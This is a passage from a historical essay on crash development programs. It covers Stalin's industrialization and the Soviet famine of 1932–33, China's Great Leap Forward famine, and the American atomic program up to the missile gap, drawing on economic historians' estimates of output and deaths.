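The year before, managers had promised industrial growth of 31 or 32 per cent and achieved 25. Stalin pointed out that even this was remarkable when production was falling across the capitalist world. But he reasoned that because industry had reached 31 per cent in March and April, the target had been possible all along, so the managers must be at fault. An ordinary planner would probably have lowered the next target instead. Stalin said that managers signed papers without understanding production, and that "wreckers" among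 the old engineers did damage for foreign paymasters. He cited two recent trials of engineers for sabotage as warnings that the party had not taken seriously enough.

The Xhosa prophets had also blamed each missed date on people who hadn't obeyed properly. In the Soviet case the explanation was partly true, since many managers were badly trained, and Stalin blamed the party leadership too. But he accepted no result as evidence that the target was wrong. A manager who warned that 45 per cent was impossible risked sounding like a wrecker, so fewer people would have reported bad news.

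The targets had more effect on the countryside than on the factories. From late 1929 the government forced peasants to give up their family farms and join large collective ones, from which it could take grain much more easily. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households were in collectives, and almost 70 per cent in Ukraine. During the 1930s the state deported about 2.3 million people as *kulaks*, its word for better-off peasants, whom it accused of resisting. It exported part of the grain it collected and used the rest to feed the cities or build up reserves. The planners of 1928 had set the grain quotas to leave peasants enough food to work productively, but they had assumed much larger harvests than the collectives produced.

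### The famine of 1932–33

The 1931 harvest was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government didn't lower its demands, and some peasants who had too little left ate the seed for the following year. The 1932 harvest was worse. This time Stalin cut the quotas, but he also sent two of his closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to collect what remained. Officials seized food other than grain from villages that missed their quotas, banned deliveries of manufactured goods to them and deported some of the inhabitants. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of the two regions so that peasants could not leave to find food.

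Soviet officials publicly exaggerated the size of the harvest, so Markevich and colleagues calculated it from formerly secret procurement records. By their figures, Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7, 7.3 and 4.2 million tons in those years, so its share rose from a third to nearly half. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians kept about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, against an estimated need of 0.78 kilograms.

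If the state had taken nothing from the countryside, rural people would have had 1.01 kilograms. If Ukraine had fed its own cities and exported nothing, everyone there would have had 0.79. Storage losses would have erased the small margin between 0.79 and the 0.78 standard, but that standard is enough for people doing heavy work and well above what they need to survive. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain. Allen similarly blames the way the government distributed food, because the Soviet Union had about as many calories per person in 1932 as in 1929, a lean year without a famine.

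Estimates of the famine deaths vary widely, from 5 to 10.8 million, because registration broke down and many infants died unrecorded. Historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put the toll at 5.5 to 6.5 million. Ukraine lost between 2.6 and 3.9 million people. Kazakhstan lost 1 to 1.5 million, a larger share of its population than any other republic.

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that so many Ukrainians died because they lived in a grain region that had bad weather, and that the government had no special bias against them. Markevich and colleagues tested this on 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per head, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths, and the state took more grain from them. Harvest size did not predict deaths. The pattern also held for Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus. Markevich and colleagues calculate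 that famine deaths in the three republics would have been 77 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

Nineteen provinces is a small sample, but the finding also holds among the much smaller districts. No one has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine, and the statistics cannot show what he intended. He may have wanted to break the peasants who resisted most, many of whom were Ukrainian, which would produce much the same pattern in the data as ethnic hostility. Weather looks like a weaker explanation. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* reports Natalya Naumenko's findings that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest and that districts with more collective farms had more deaths.

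Stalin knew of warnings of famine. In his report of 7 January 1933 he read out foreign verdicts on the plan, including a *New York Times* judgment that collectivization had brought Russia "to the verge of famine", and called such critics "mediaeval fossils to whom facts mean nothing". Starvation deaths peaked in the following months. That May he wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

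### Did it pay?

Allen thinks the industrial drive itself worked. He built a fifty-equation simulation of the Soviet economy, inspired by Feldman's model, and reran the years from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. The first run is a capitalist economy in which firms hire only workers whose output covers their wages, and only 7 per cent of new machines are used to make more machines, as in the 1920s. Output rises from 201 billion rubles in 1928 to 241 billion in 1939, at 1937 prices, which is no growth per head.

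He then changes one policy at a time. Raising the machine share to 23 per cent, its level in the mid-1930s, lifts output to 290 billion. Giving firms production targets and letting them run at a loss, so that they hire people who would otherwise be idle on farms, lifts it to 348 billion. Adding collectivization brings it to 365 billion, only 5 per cent more. Actual output in 1939 was 345 billion, so a country that had kept the NEP's private farms would have done about as well.

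Allen's machine share is the same quantity as Feldman's *g*, and it rose much less in reality than in the worked example. If the same imaginary country raises its share from 7 to 23 per cent, yearly consumption catches up with what it would have been at 7 per cent after seven or eight years, and total consumption catches up after about eleven. A moderate push toward heavy industry therefore involves a much shorter wait than a reckless one.

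Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Real wages fell in most urban jobs, so the gain went mostly to peasants who moved to the cities, where even a poor worker consumed more than a villager had. Peasants who stayed behind lost income under collectivization, a loss that does not occur in Allen's simulations of the same investment under the NEP. Other historians doubt his estimate of consumption. Davies and co-authors criticize how he calculated the food available for people to eat, and household surveys show people eating less. One study of those surveys found that farm families ate 20 per cent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s.

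Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski use a different method in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, the published version of their work. They model an economy with a farm sector and an industrial sector, and measure the barriers that keep workers and capital from moving to where they would produce more. For example, city wages under the tsars were twice village wages, which suggests that something was stopping villagers from moving. The economists estimate these barriers for 1885–1913, project the tsarist economy forward to 1940, and compare the projection with what happened.

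Moving a fifth of all workers from farms to factories would have raised output by 69 per cent if both sectors had stayed as productive as before, but productivity fell below the tsarist trend by about 10 per cent in farming and 7 per cent in industry. Stalin's economy ended up only slightly ahead of where the tsarist one was heading. In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev says that a tsarist economy without industrial monopolies would have had about 50 per cent more output per head by 1940 than the Soviet Union did.

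The same economists' 2013 working paper also found that people were significantly worse off under Stalin than in the tsarist projection, because the economy produced about as much but put far more into investment, leaving less to consume. The calculation leaves out the harm done by repression, and the average doesn't show how much worse some people fared, including the children who died in 1933.

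The two sides disagree mainly about what Russia would have become without the revolution. Allen thinks tsarist growth relied on a rise in the world price of wheat that ended after 1913, so projecting that growth forward overstates how well the old regime would have done. Most other wheat exporters did stagnate or decline between the wars. Estimates from a third method, which predicts Russia's path from those of similar countries, mostly suggest that without the revolution Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, though Zhuravskaya and colleagues warn that the result changes with the assumptions.

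Allen and Guriev agree much more about collectivization, which killed more people than any other part of the program and had the weakest economic case. In Allen's simulation, it adds almost nothing to output and lowers consumption. Guriev also expects that continuing the NEP without collectivization would have done substantially better, although the working paper's result depends on how fast productivity would have grown. If it had grown at only the tsarist rate of 0.5 per cent a year, Stalin's economy would have overtaken the NEP one by the end of the 1930s, while still leaving people worse off.

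### The war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, ten years and four months after Stalin set his ten-year deadline. The new steelworks and tractor plants helped arm the forces that stopped the invasion. The war killed about 26.5 million Soviet people, and a German victory would have been even worse. Many people who regard the famine as a crime still think the crash program saved the country.

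Comparisons of total output cannot refute the argument that the Soviet Union needed Stalin's industrialization to win the Second World War. Two economies of the same size can have very different numbers of steel mills, and Stalin's put far more into investment than the projected tsarist economy would have. If the war was coming anyway, a country with more consumption and less heavy industry might have lost it.

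But the argument justifies the steel mills much better than it justifies collectivization, the famine or the Terror. In Allen's NEP simulation, the same investment in heavy industry yields nearly the same output with peasants still on their own farms. Closing Ukraine's borders in 1933 did not increase arms production, and the famine killed millions of people who might have fought or worked in 1941. The government also executed about 765,000 people in the Great Terror of 1937–38, including much of the army's high command. Stalin was right that an attack would come, but Hitler was not yet in power when he gave the speech in 1931, and neither Stalin nor his listeners could have known that the country had ten years.

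### Communism by 1980

Stalin died in 1953, and life did improve for most Soviet citizens afterwards. In 1961, under his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, the Party promised in a new Programme that the country would have built communism "in the main" by 1980. According to a 1983 newspaper article in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, the Soviet Union was supposed to be producing more per person than the United States by 1970, with no heavy physical labor left and a shorter working day than any other country. By 1980 it was supposed to have an "abundance of material and cultural goods", and people would be close to receiving whatever they needed.

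Unlike the distant goals Herzen had complained about, this goal was unusually easy to test, and the country missed it by a wide margin. Growth in output per head slowed from 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s to 0.7 per cent in the 1980s. Allen attributes this to the Soviet Union running out of spare farm workers. While workers were available, each new factory added output, but by the 1970s planners were building plants that nobody was free to operate, and 10 to 12 per cent of new capital stood unused. In terms of Feldman's model, *a* had fallen. Mao's government had meanwhile borrowed much of the Soviet approach.

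The party handled the missed date quietly. Novosti Press Agency's *The 26th Congress of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (1981) includes a resolution, passed weeks after the end of 1980, on redrafting the Programme. The new version, which the party adopted in 1986, set no date for communism. It described the country as having reached "the stage of developed socialism" and said that the years since 1961 had "confirmed the correctness" of the old Programme's main positions.

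## China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–61

Mao Zedong, leader of the Communist Party that had ruled China since 1949, thought Stalin had turned Soviet peasants against their government by taking too much of their grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, recount that in 1957 Mao warned party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake". Within three years his own government had made the same mistake on a larger scale. The famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them villagers, more than any other famine on record.

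### Fifteen years, then five

Mao gave the first date for overtaking Britain at a conference of the world's Communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. Nikita Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union would overtake America in fifteen years. Mao replied that China, "possibly, will overtake England" in the same time, according to *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957). He measured the race by steel output, which was then 5.2 million tons a year in China. He expected it to reach 10 to 12 million in five years, 20 to 25 million in ten and 40 to 45 million in fifteen. British Communists had told him that Britain could reach 30 million at most. He admitted that he might be praising his country too much, and said the delegates could criticize him for it at the next conference.

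By the following summer Mao had abandoned this caution. In *Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting* (1958), a speech of 21 June to the commission that ran the armed forces, he said that China could be making 60 million tons of steel in five years, more than Britain, Germany, France or Italy. It would pass the Soviet Union in seven years and "certainly" pass the United States in ten. His five-year forecast had grown at least fivefold in seven months, and developments in China's steelworks could not explain the increase.

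The Great Leap promised more than steel. Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, writes that in 1958 Mao announced a leap into "full-fledged communism", the stage at which everyone would receive what they needed. Campaign slogans promised lasting happiness in return for a few years of hard work.

Much of the hurry came from rivalry within the communist world. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* describes a campaign to outproduce Britain and to reach communism before the Soviet Union. The historians Shen and Xia, quoted in Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview*, think Mao's real aim was to beat the Soviet Union, although China still depended on Soviet aid.

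Stalin had told his managers that a backward country gets beaten. Mao told the Moscow conference nearly the opposite, that the West "has been forever left behind" and that imperialism was like the sun at five in the afternoon. Because he believed his enemies were in decline, he had less reason to rush than a leader who expected an invasion, and his own plan called for fifteen years of peace. He still wanted a navy and atomic bombs, and he took the possibility of war seriously.

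Mao also said in the Moscow speech that a nuclear war might kill a third of humanity, or even half, and that half "would not be that bad" because imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. He was talking about a war that others might start, but he was weighing a temporary loss, however large, against a lasting gain.

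Some of Mao's senior colleagues wanted a slower pace. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how, at a series of conferences in 1958, Mao accused Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning with Zhou, of "rightist conservatism" until they publicly confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Politburo, the party's top committee. Provincial officials could easily see that Mao rewarded enthusiasm.

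### Communes, canteens and dams

At the end of August 1958 the party ordered villages into people's communes, which were very large collective farms. Peasants had already lost most of their private land, and by the end of the decade they earned no wages and could not legally trade. The commune stored the grain and cooked it in free canteens, and families were forbidden to keep their own stores. Survivors remember big meals in the early months. Peasants were also forbidden to move away. If the commune ran out of food, families had no land, stored grain or market to fall back on.

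The campaign also took people away from farming. According to Fan and colleagues, about 41 million farm workers, 21 per cent of the total, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them made iron and steel or did other heavy industrial work in the countryside, and 16 million moved to jobs in the cities. Huge crews dug reservoirs and canals.

### Iron from everybody

The government's steel target for 1958 was 10.7 million tons, double the previous year's 5.35 million, according to Time's 1958 report *The Year of the Leap*. In Moscow, Mao had expected China to take five years to reach this level.

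Wagner complains in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* that historians have confused several kinds of furnace. The party began with a sensible idea, recommended by engineers in June 1957, to build small modern blast furnaces of 30 to 50 cubic meters, each serving its own district, because China lacked the railways to supply everyone from a few giant plants. Later that year the party began its Anti-Rightist Campaign against critics, dismissing or demoting engineers and economists who warned of bad consequences.

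In April 1958 the government planned 13,000 small steelworks. It claimed to have 50,000 by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by the middle of September. Most were probably tiny traditional furnaces, and no one knows how many produced much. In September Mao visited a traditional works in Anhui province, was impressed by how simple it looked, and called on everyone to make steel.

Running a small iron furnace took skill. The people who did it well had served long apprenticeships and judged the furnace by sound, smell and color, and most of them lived in the poorest and most remote regions. The backyard furnaces failed, and the party dropped the campaign after a couple of months. In August 1959 Zhou Enlai reported that China had made 13.69 million tons of pig iron, the crude metal from which steel is made, in 1958. Modern plants had produced 9.5 million tons of that total, which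 excluded another 4 to 5 million tons unfit for steelmaking. Even at serious small ironworks a ton cost 250 yuan on average, about five months' pay for an industrial worker, and 852 yuan at one of them.

The steel drive is hard to separate from the famine, because Mao sent the peasants out to build furnaces on 29 September, in the harvest season. Wagner, however, treats the famine separately and concludes that the steel drive was a failure but not the catastrophe people often describe.

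### From record harvests to empty canteens

The false harvest reports began as a contest. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of 2,015 *jin* per *mu*, about 15 tons per hectare. Other places claimed more within days, and officials called each new record a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellites. By 5 September someone in Guangdong was claiming 60,437 *jin* of rice per *mu*, about 450 tons per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square meter. The true national average for grain that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare.

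Whole provinces also exaggerated their harvests. Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 output that 22 provinces reported with what they actually grew, and all 22 had overstated it. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13 per cent. Sichuan reported twice its actual harvest, and Shandong about four times.

Mao and his colleagues knew that some of the reported harvest was invented. In November 1958 the vice premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. He put the national harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed 375 million in the worst case. Even the lower figure was nearly double the real harvest of about 200 million tons, because Tan had no reliable numbers to start from.

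The leaders acted on these figures. They worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain so that the soil could recover. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than that of 1958, yet the state took at least a tenth more grain from the villages. It used most of this grain to feed the cities and exported 4.16 million tons, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s.

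State collectors came after the autumn harvest. Communes often delivered their full quota even when this left them short of food. Many local leaders believed the government would send grain back if they ran out, as it had in earlier years, and others feared punishment. In early 1960 the canteens ran out of food. People ate unripe crops in the fields, and the old and the very young died in the greatest numbers.

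When villagers said they had no more grain, officials often concluded that they were hiding some and ran "anti-hiding" campaigns to find it. The suspicion had some basis, because village leaders had for years under-reported harvests to keep more food for their people, and in the late 1950s newspapers listed the practice among "ten evils". But when officials took an empty granary as evidence of hidden grain, starving people had no way to show that they were starving. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, officials stopped refugees from leaving and persecuted peasants who resisted the quotas. At least a million people died there between October 1959 and April 1960. Mao received a report about Xinyang on 24 October 1960.

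Bad news had few other ways to reach the top. The government had closed the private grain markets, so shortages could not show up as rising prices. Newspapers were full of claims of record output, and local officials stage-managed the tours of visiting leaders. Provincial statisticians answered to provincial leaders. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised them to report whatever numbers pleased those leaders and to keep the real ones to themselves in case the central government ever asked.

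### Lushan

In early 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, traveled to Hunan and concluded that the production figures were inflated. Chen Yun came to a similar view in Henan. According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, Mao was concerned by their reports, but a revolt in Tibet in March distracted him and the other leaders.

In July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort, and Peng wrote Mao a long letter criticizing his radicalism and the false reports of high yields. Mao purged him. Meng and colleagues call Peng the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though Fan and colleagues say the letter did not mention famine.

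Peng fell before the state collected the autumn harvest of 1959, so lower quotas could still have saved a great many people. Afterwards, frightened officials reported high yields again and concealed deaths. The party pressed on with the Leap, and over 1959 and 1960 it moved more than 23 million additional workers from the countryside to the cities. Fan and colleagues estimate that 4.08 million people died of the famine in 1959 and 10.12 million in 1960.

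How much Mao knew is disputed. Fan and colleagues studied grain transfers between 1954 and 1966 to find out. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959, provincial officials were sending more grain back to villages where the famine was worse. The central government did not ease its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial officials knew about the famine and the leaders in Beijing did not.

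The same pattern would appear if the leaders had known and decided to carry on. Fan and colleagues find this implausible because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao reversed most of his policies in 1961. Mao's remark in Moscow about losing half of humanity makes it slightly more plausible. So does his 1959 statement, quoted by Schmalzer, that "To distribute resources evenly will only ruin the Great Leap Forward", although the quotation alone doesn't show whether he meant food or investment. Even if Mao didn't know, he would still be to blame, because he had punished the minister who tried to tell him.

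Relief worked quickly once it came. In 1960 the state held 16.5 million tons of grain in its granaries and imported 66,000 tons. In 1961 it imported 5.8 million tons and sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. It also let families cook at home again and moved workers back to their villages. Deaths fell to about two million that year, even though the villages kept less of their own harvest than in any other year of the famine.

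### Why better farmland had more deaths

Meng and colleagues estimated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China still had 2,329 calories per person per day. They put daily needs at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. If the average villager had enough, millions could have starved only because the food was very unevenly distributed.

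They then compared 19 provinces, which held 77 per cent of the population. Because officials had falsified the harvest figures, the economists estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population. In normal years, death rates were not clearly related to how much grain a province grew per person. During the famine, provinces that grew more per person had higher death rates. The economists found the same pattern in 511 counties, where they measured the famine by how few people born in those years were still alive at the 1990 census.

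Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and didn't change it when the harvest failed. They illustrate this with an imaginary country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. One year in five, the harvest is 20 per cent smaller. The planner sets quotas so that everyone will eat equally on average.

| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Fixed quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
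|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (good land) | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B (poor land) | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In a bad year, people in the most productive farming areas go hungry even though those areas still grow the most food, because their harvests fall by more tons while their quotas stay the same.

The economists tested this on the real provinces by measuring the gap between the actual harvest and the one planners would have projected from figures at least two years old. More people died where the gap was larger. By a rough calculation, the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths, depending on what else the estimate allows for. Most of the deaths must have had other causes, or causes the method can't detect. The 804-calorie threshold is very low, but the average was above the higher threshold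 too, so the puzzle doesn't depend on using the lower one.

Fan and colleagues accept that the system was rigid but dispute the reason. When the Yangtze and Huai rivers flooded in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's grain quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent it grain. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell tended to give up less grain. They think the government could adjust quotas when its leaders had accurate reports. Meng and colleagues reply, in effect, that the 1954 relief was not proportional to the losses.

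The two explanations imply different ways the famine could have been prevented. If the quotas failed only because the reports were false, honest reporting would have prevented it. If the government needed more than a year to learn the size of a harvest, even honest reports would have arrived too late, and China would have needed a rule that reduced quotas as soon as a harvest failed. Both problems were present in 1959.

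### Did ambition kill?

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011), the best-known study of why officials took too much grain, is now in doubt. It compared provinces by the party rank of their leaders. Below the Politburo, the party's Central Committee had full members and, one step lower, alternate members. According to *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011), full members had little left to gain because the Politburo was almost closed to anyone who had not taken part in the revolution's early struggles. Alternate members could still hope to become full ones.

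Kung and Chen reported that provinces governed by alternate members of the Central Committee had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than provinces governed by full members, and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

The *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023) listing possible errors, including misreported statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators, that "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) had already used a stricter method, comparing only officials who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, who should otherwise have been much alike. It found a gap in grain procurement between the two groups three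 times as large as the gap between all full and all alternate members. This result is consistent with the article's finding, but it comes from one of the two original authors, and the 16.83 per cent figure should not be relied on.

Meng and colleagues also tested several measures of political zeal, such as how many people a province had purged in 1957. These measures explained very little about where people died, and the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. That counts against the idea that a few fanatical leaders caused most of the deaths. It is weaker evidence against the role of pressure that every province felt, and all 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues checked had inflated their harvests. The purge of Pan Fusheng and the advice of Xue Muqiao are better evidence of that pressure than the disputed statistics.

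### Counting the dead

Meng and colleagues cite three estimates of the death toll: 16.5 million by Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by Frank Dikötter. Fan and colleagues' yearly figures add up to about 17 million. Kung (2022), in *The Political Economy of China's Great Leap Famine*, estimates that some 30 million died out of a population of 660 million.

The estimates differ mainly because many deaths went unregistered, and researchers have to judge how many. Estimates that stay close to the official records are near the bottom of the range. Researchers also have to choose a normal death rate to subtract. Fan and colleagues used the average of 1955–57, while Meng and colleagues used a longer period on both sides of the famine. Some totals cover three calendar years and others begin in 1958. Even the lowest estimate is higher than the highest estimate for the Soviet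 famine of the early 1930s.

### Weather, debts and dams

The Chinese government blamed the weather and dishonest local officials. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward* reports that Mao blamed most of the difficulties on bad weather and natural disasters but took responsibility for some policy errors. Weather did play some part. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to government policies, and weather could help explain the other 39 per cent. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, studied county records of rainfall, temperature and deaths and found that weather played only a minor role in Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces. He also argues that local officials share the blame with Mao and the central leaders.

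Even if the weather had caused the whole drop in output, it would not explain the deaths, because the 1959 harvest still provided about 2,400 calories a day for every person in China. The state also decided, for reasons other than the weather, to export a record amount of grain and to sow less of it.

Propaganda also claimed that China had to export grain to repay its debts to the Soviet Union. But grain exports peaked in 1959, and according to Fan and colleagues the pressure to repay came only after 1961. China's foreign reserves stayed at about 100 million dollars in the famine years because the extra exports paid for extra imports. The state was trading grain for industrial equipment to serve the Leap's goal of industrialization.

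Defenders also point to what the Leap built, some of which lasted. Workers built the Miyun reservoir between 1958 and 1960, and it still supplies water to Beijing. Wagner thinks the small modern ironworks were a valuable addition to the big Soviet-style plants. He describes one in Hubei, a region with a long tradition of ironmaking, that probably made good steel for local use.

These are real gains, but they don't justify what the government did. Engineers had recommended the small ironworks in 1957, before the Leap, at a scale that would not have left the fields without workers. Peasants could have dug reservoirs in winter, when there was less farm work, and kept their own grain. China overtook Britain in steel production in the mid-1970s, only a few years later than Mao had first predicted, but long after it had abandoned the backyard furnaces and the free canteens.

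## The American atomic program, 1939–63

American living standards rose while the government built its atomic arsenal, and the hardship fell on smaller groups, such as Pacific islanders, uranium miners and families downwind of the test sites. Officials told some of these people that they were helping humanity, and told others nothing. The promise of atomic abundance was thirty years older than the program, which began in 1939, when physicists warned of a German bomb.

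### Eden from uranium

The promise goes back to Frederick Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book of public lectures. Soddy, a British chemist, had worked out with the physicist Ernest Rutherford that radioactive atoms give off energy as they change into atoms of other elements. Uranium released its energy too slowly to be of practical use, but Soddy wrote that people who learned to speed up the process could transform a desert continent, thaw the poles and "make the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden".

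The people Soddy had in mind belonged to a forgotten civilization that he imagined had mastered the atom long ago. His early version of the promise included a warning, since he supposed that this civilization might have lost everything "by a single mistake", which could be the origin of the legend of the Fall. He gave no date for the promise and admitted that scientists had "no hint of how even to begin the quest".

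In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a professor closely repeats Soddy's vision of Eden, and atomic engines reach the market in 1953. A car runs thirty-seven miles for a penny, and companies that hold the patents pay dividends of five or six hundred per cent. Meanwhile, millions of coal miners and laborers lose their jobs, banks come close to failing, and the American suicide rate quadruples. The engines work, but people suffer because there was "no scheme for the distribution of this vast new wealth". Later in the book, the great powers fight a war with what Wells called atomic bombs. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Reactors and bombs both depend on this reaction.

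### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", would live far longer, and would know of great famines only from history. The commission made America's nuclear weapons and also oversaw its civilian reactors.

In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade body, said Strauss had meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, rather than fission, the splitting of heavy ones, which powers today's reactors. It said he could not say so in 1954 because the commission's fusion program was secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to support this claim. The staff's suggestions for the speech were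 about fission reactors. Days after the speech, when reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he stressed that fusion power was a very distant prospect.

Wellock's evidence makes it much more likely that Strauss meant fission. Wellock also notes that Strauss gave the forecast as a private person, right after saying that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions. The power industry disowned the forecast. The president of an Ohio electric company called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had been free, customers would still have had to pay for the power stations and the wires.

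Strauss argued for racing the Soviet Union on weapons, but he did not think the promise of abundant electricity justified a rush to build power stations. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, he urged President Truman to hurry ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In June 1956, the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported him telling a Pittsburgh audience that "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race" and that it would be foolish to build atomic power stations at full speed just to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

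### The race with Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The Manhattan Project, whose name people now borrow when they call for a crash program on AI, got fully under way in 1942. The argument for racing has seldom had better grounds, since Hitler had conquered most of Europe and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany.

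Germany wasn't racing to build an atomic bomb. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and he needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to press ahead, given what they knew in 1942. Better intelligence could have freed money for other war production (the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944) and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

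Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb would justify an enormous effort. By the same reasoning, though, people have to keep checking that chance and reconsider the effort if it falls close to zero.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939, overcame his scruples about working on a bomb by reasoning that an Allied one would deter Hitler from using his. He reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. In March, according to *Rotblat Account*, the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany at the time, and Rotblat felt that he was being asked to betray an ally.

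In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat recalled that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans had no bomb project. The date surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, because direct proof came only at the end of the year, from an Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories. Rotblat was certain of the date. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

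### Why the others stayed

Rotblat later described why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave with him. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and planned to debate the bomb's use after the test. Some accepted that the bomb might save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, so they put off the debate until peace came. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos were content to let someone else decide.

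Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, not simply an excuse. But the project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, and Groves already had a third reason in mind. Nobody had settled in 1942 what the scientists would do if there turned out to be no German bomb, so each of them had to decide alone when to stop, in the middle of absorbing work and a world war.

Security officials made it harder to leave openly. When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented much of it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell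 party without learning that he had quit because the reason for the project had gone.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July. In August it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Forty years after the bombings, he wrote that he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

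### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent. That October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials and politicians concluded that the country was about to fall dangerously behind, and they called the shortfall the "missile gap".

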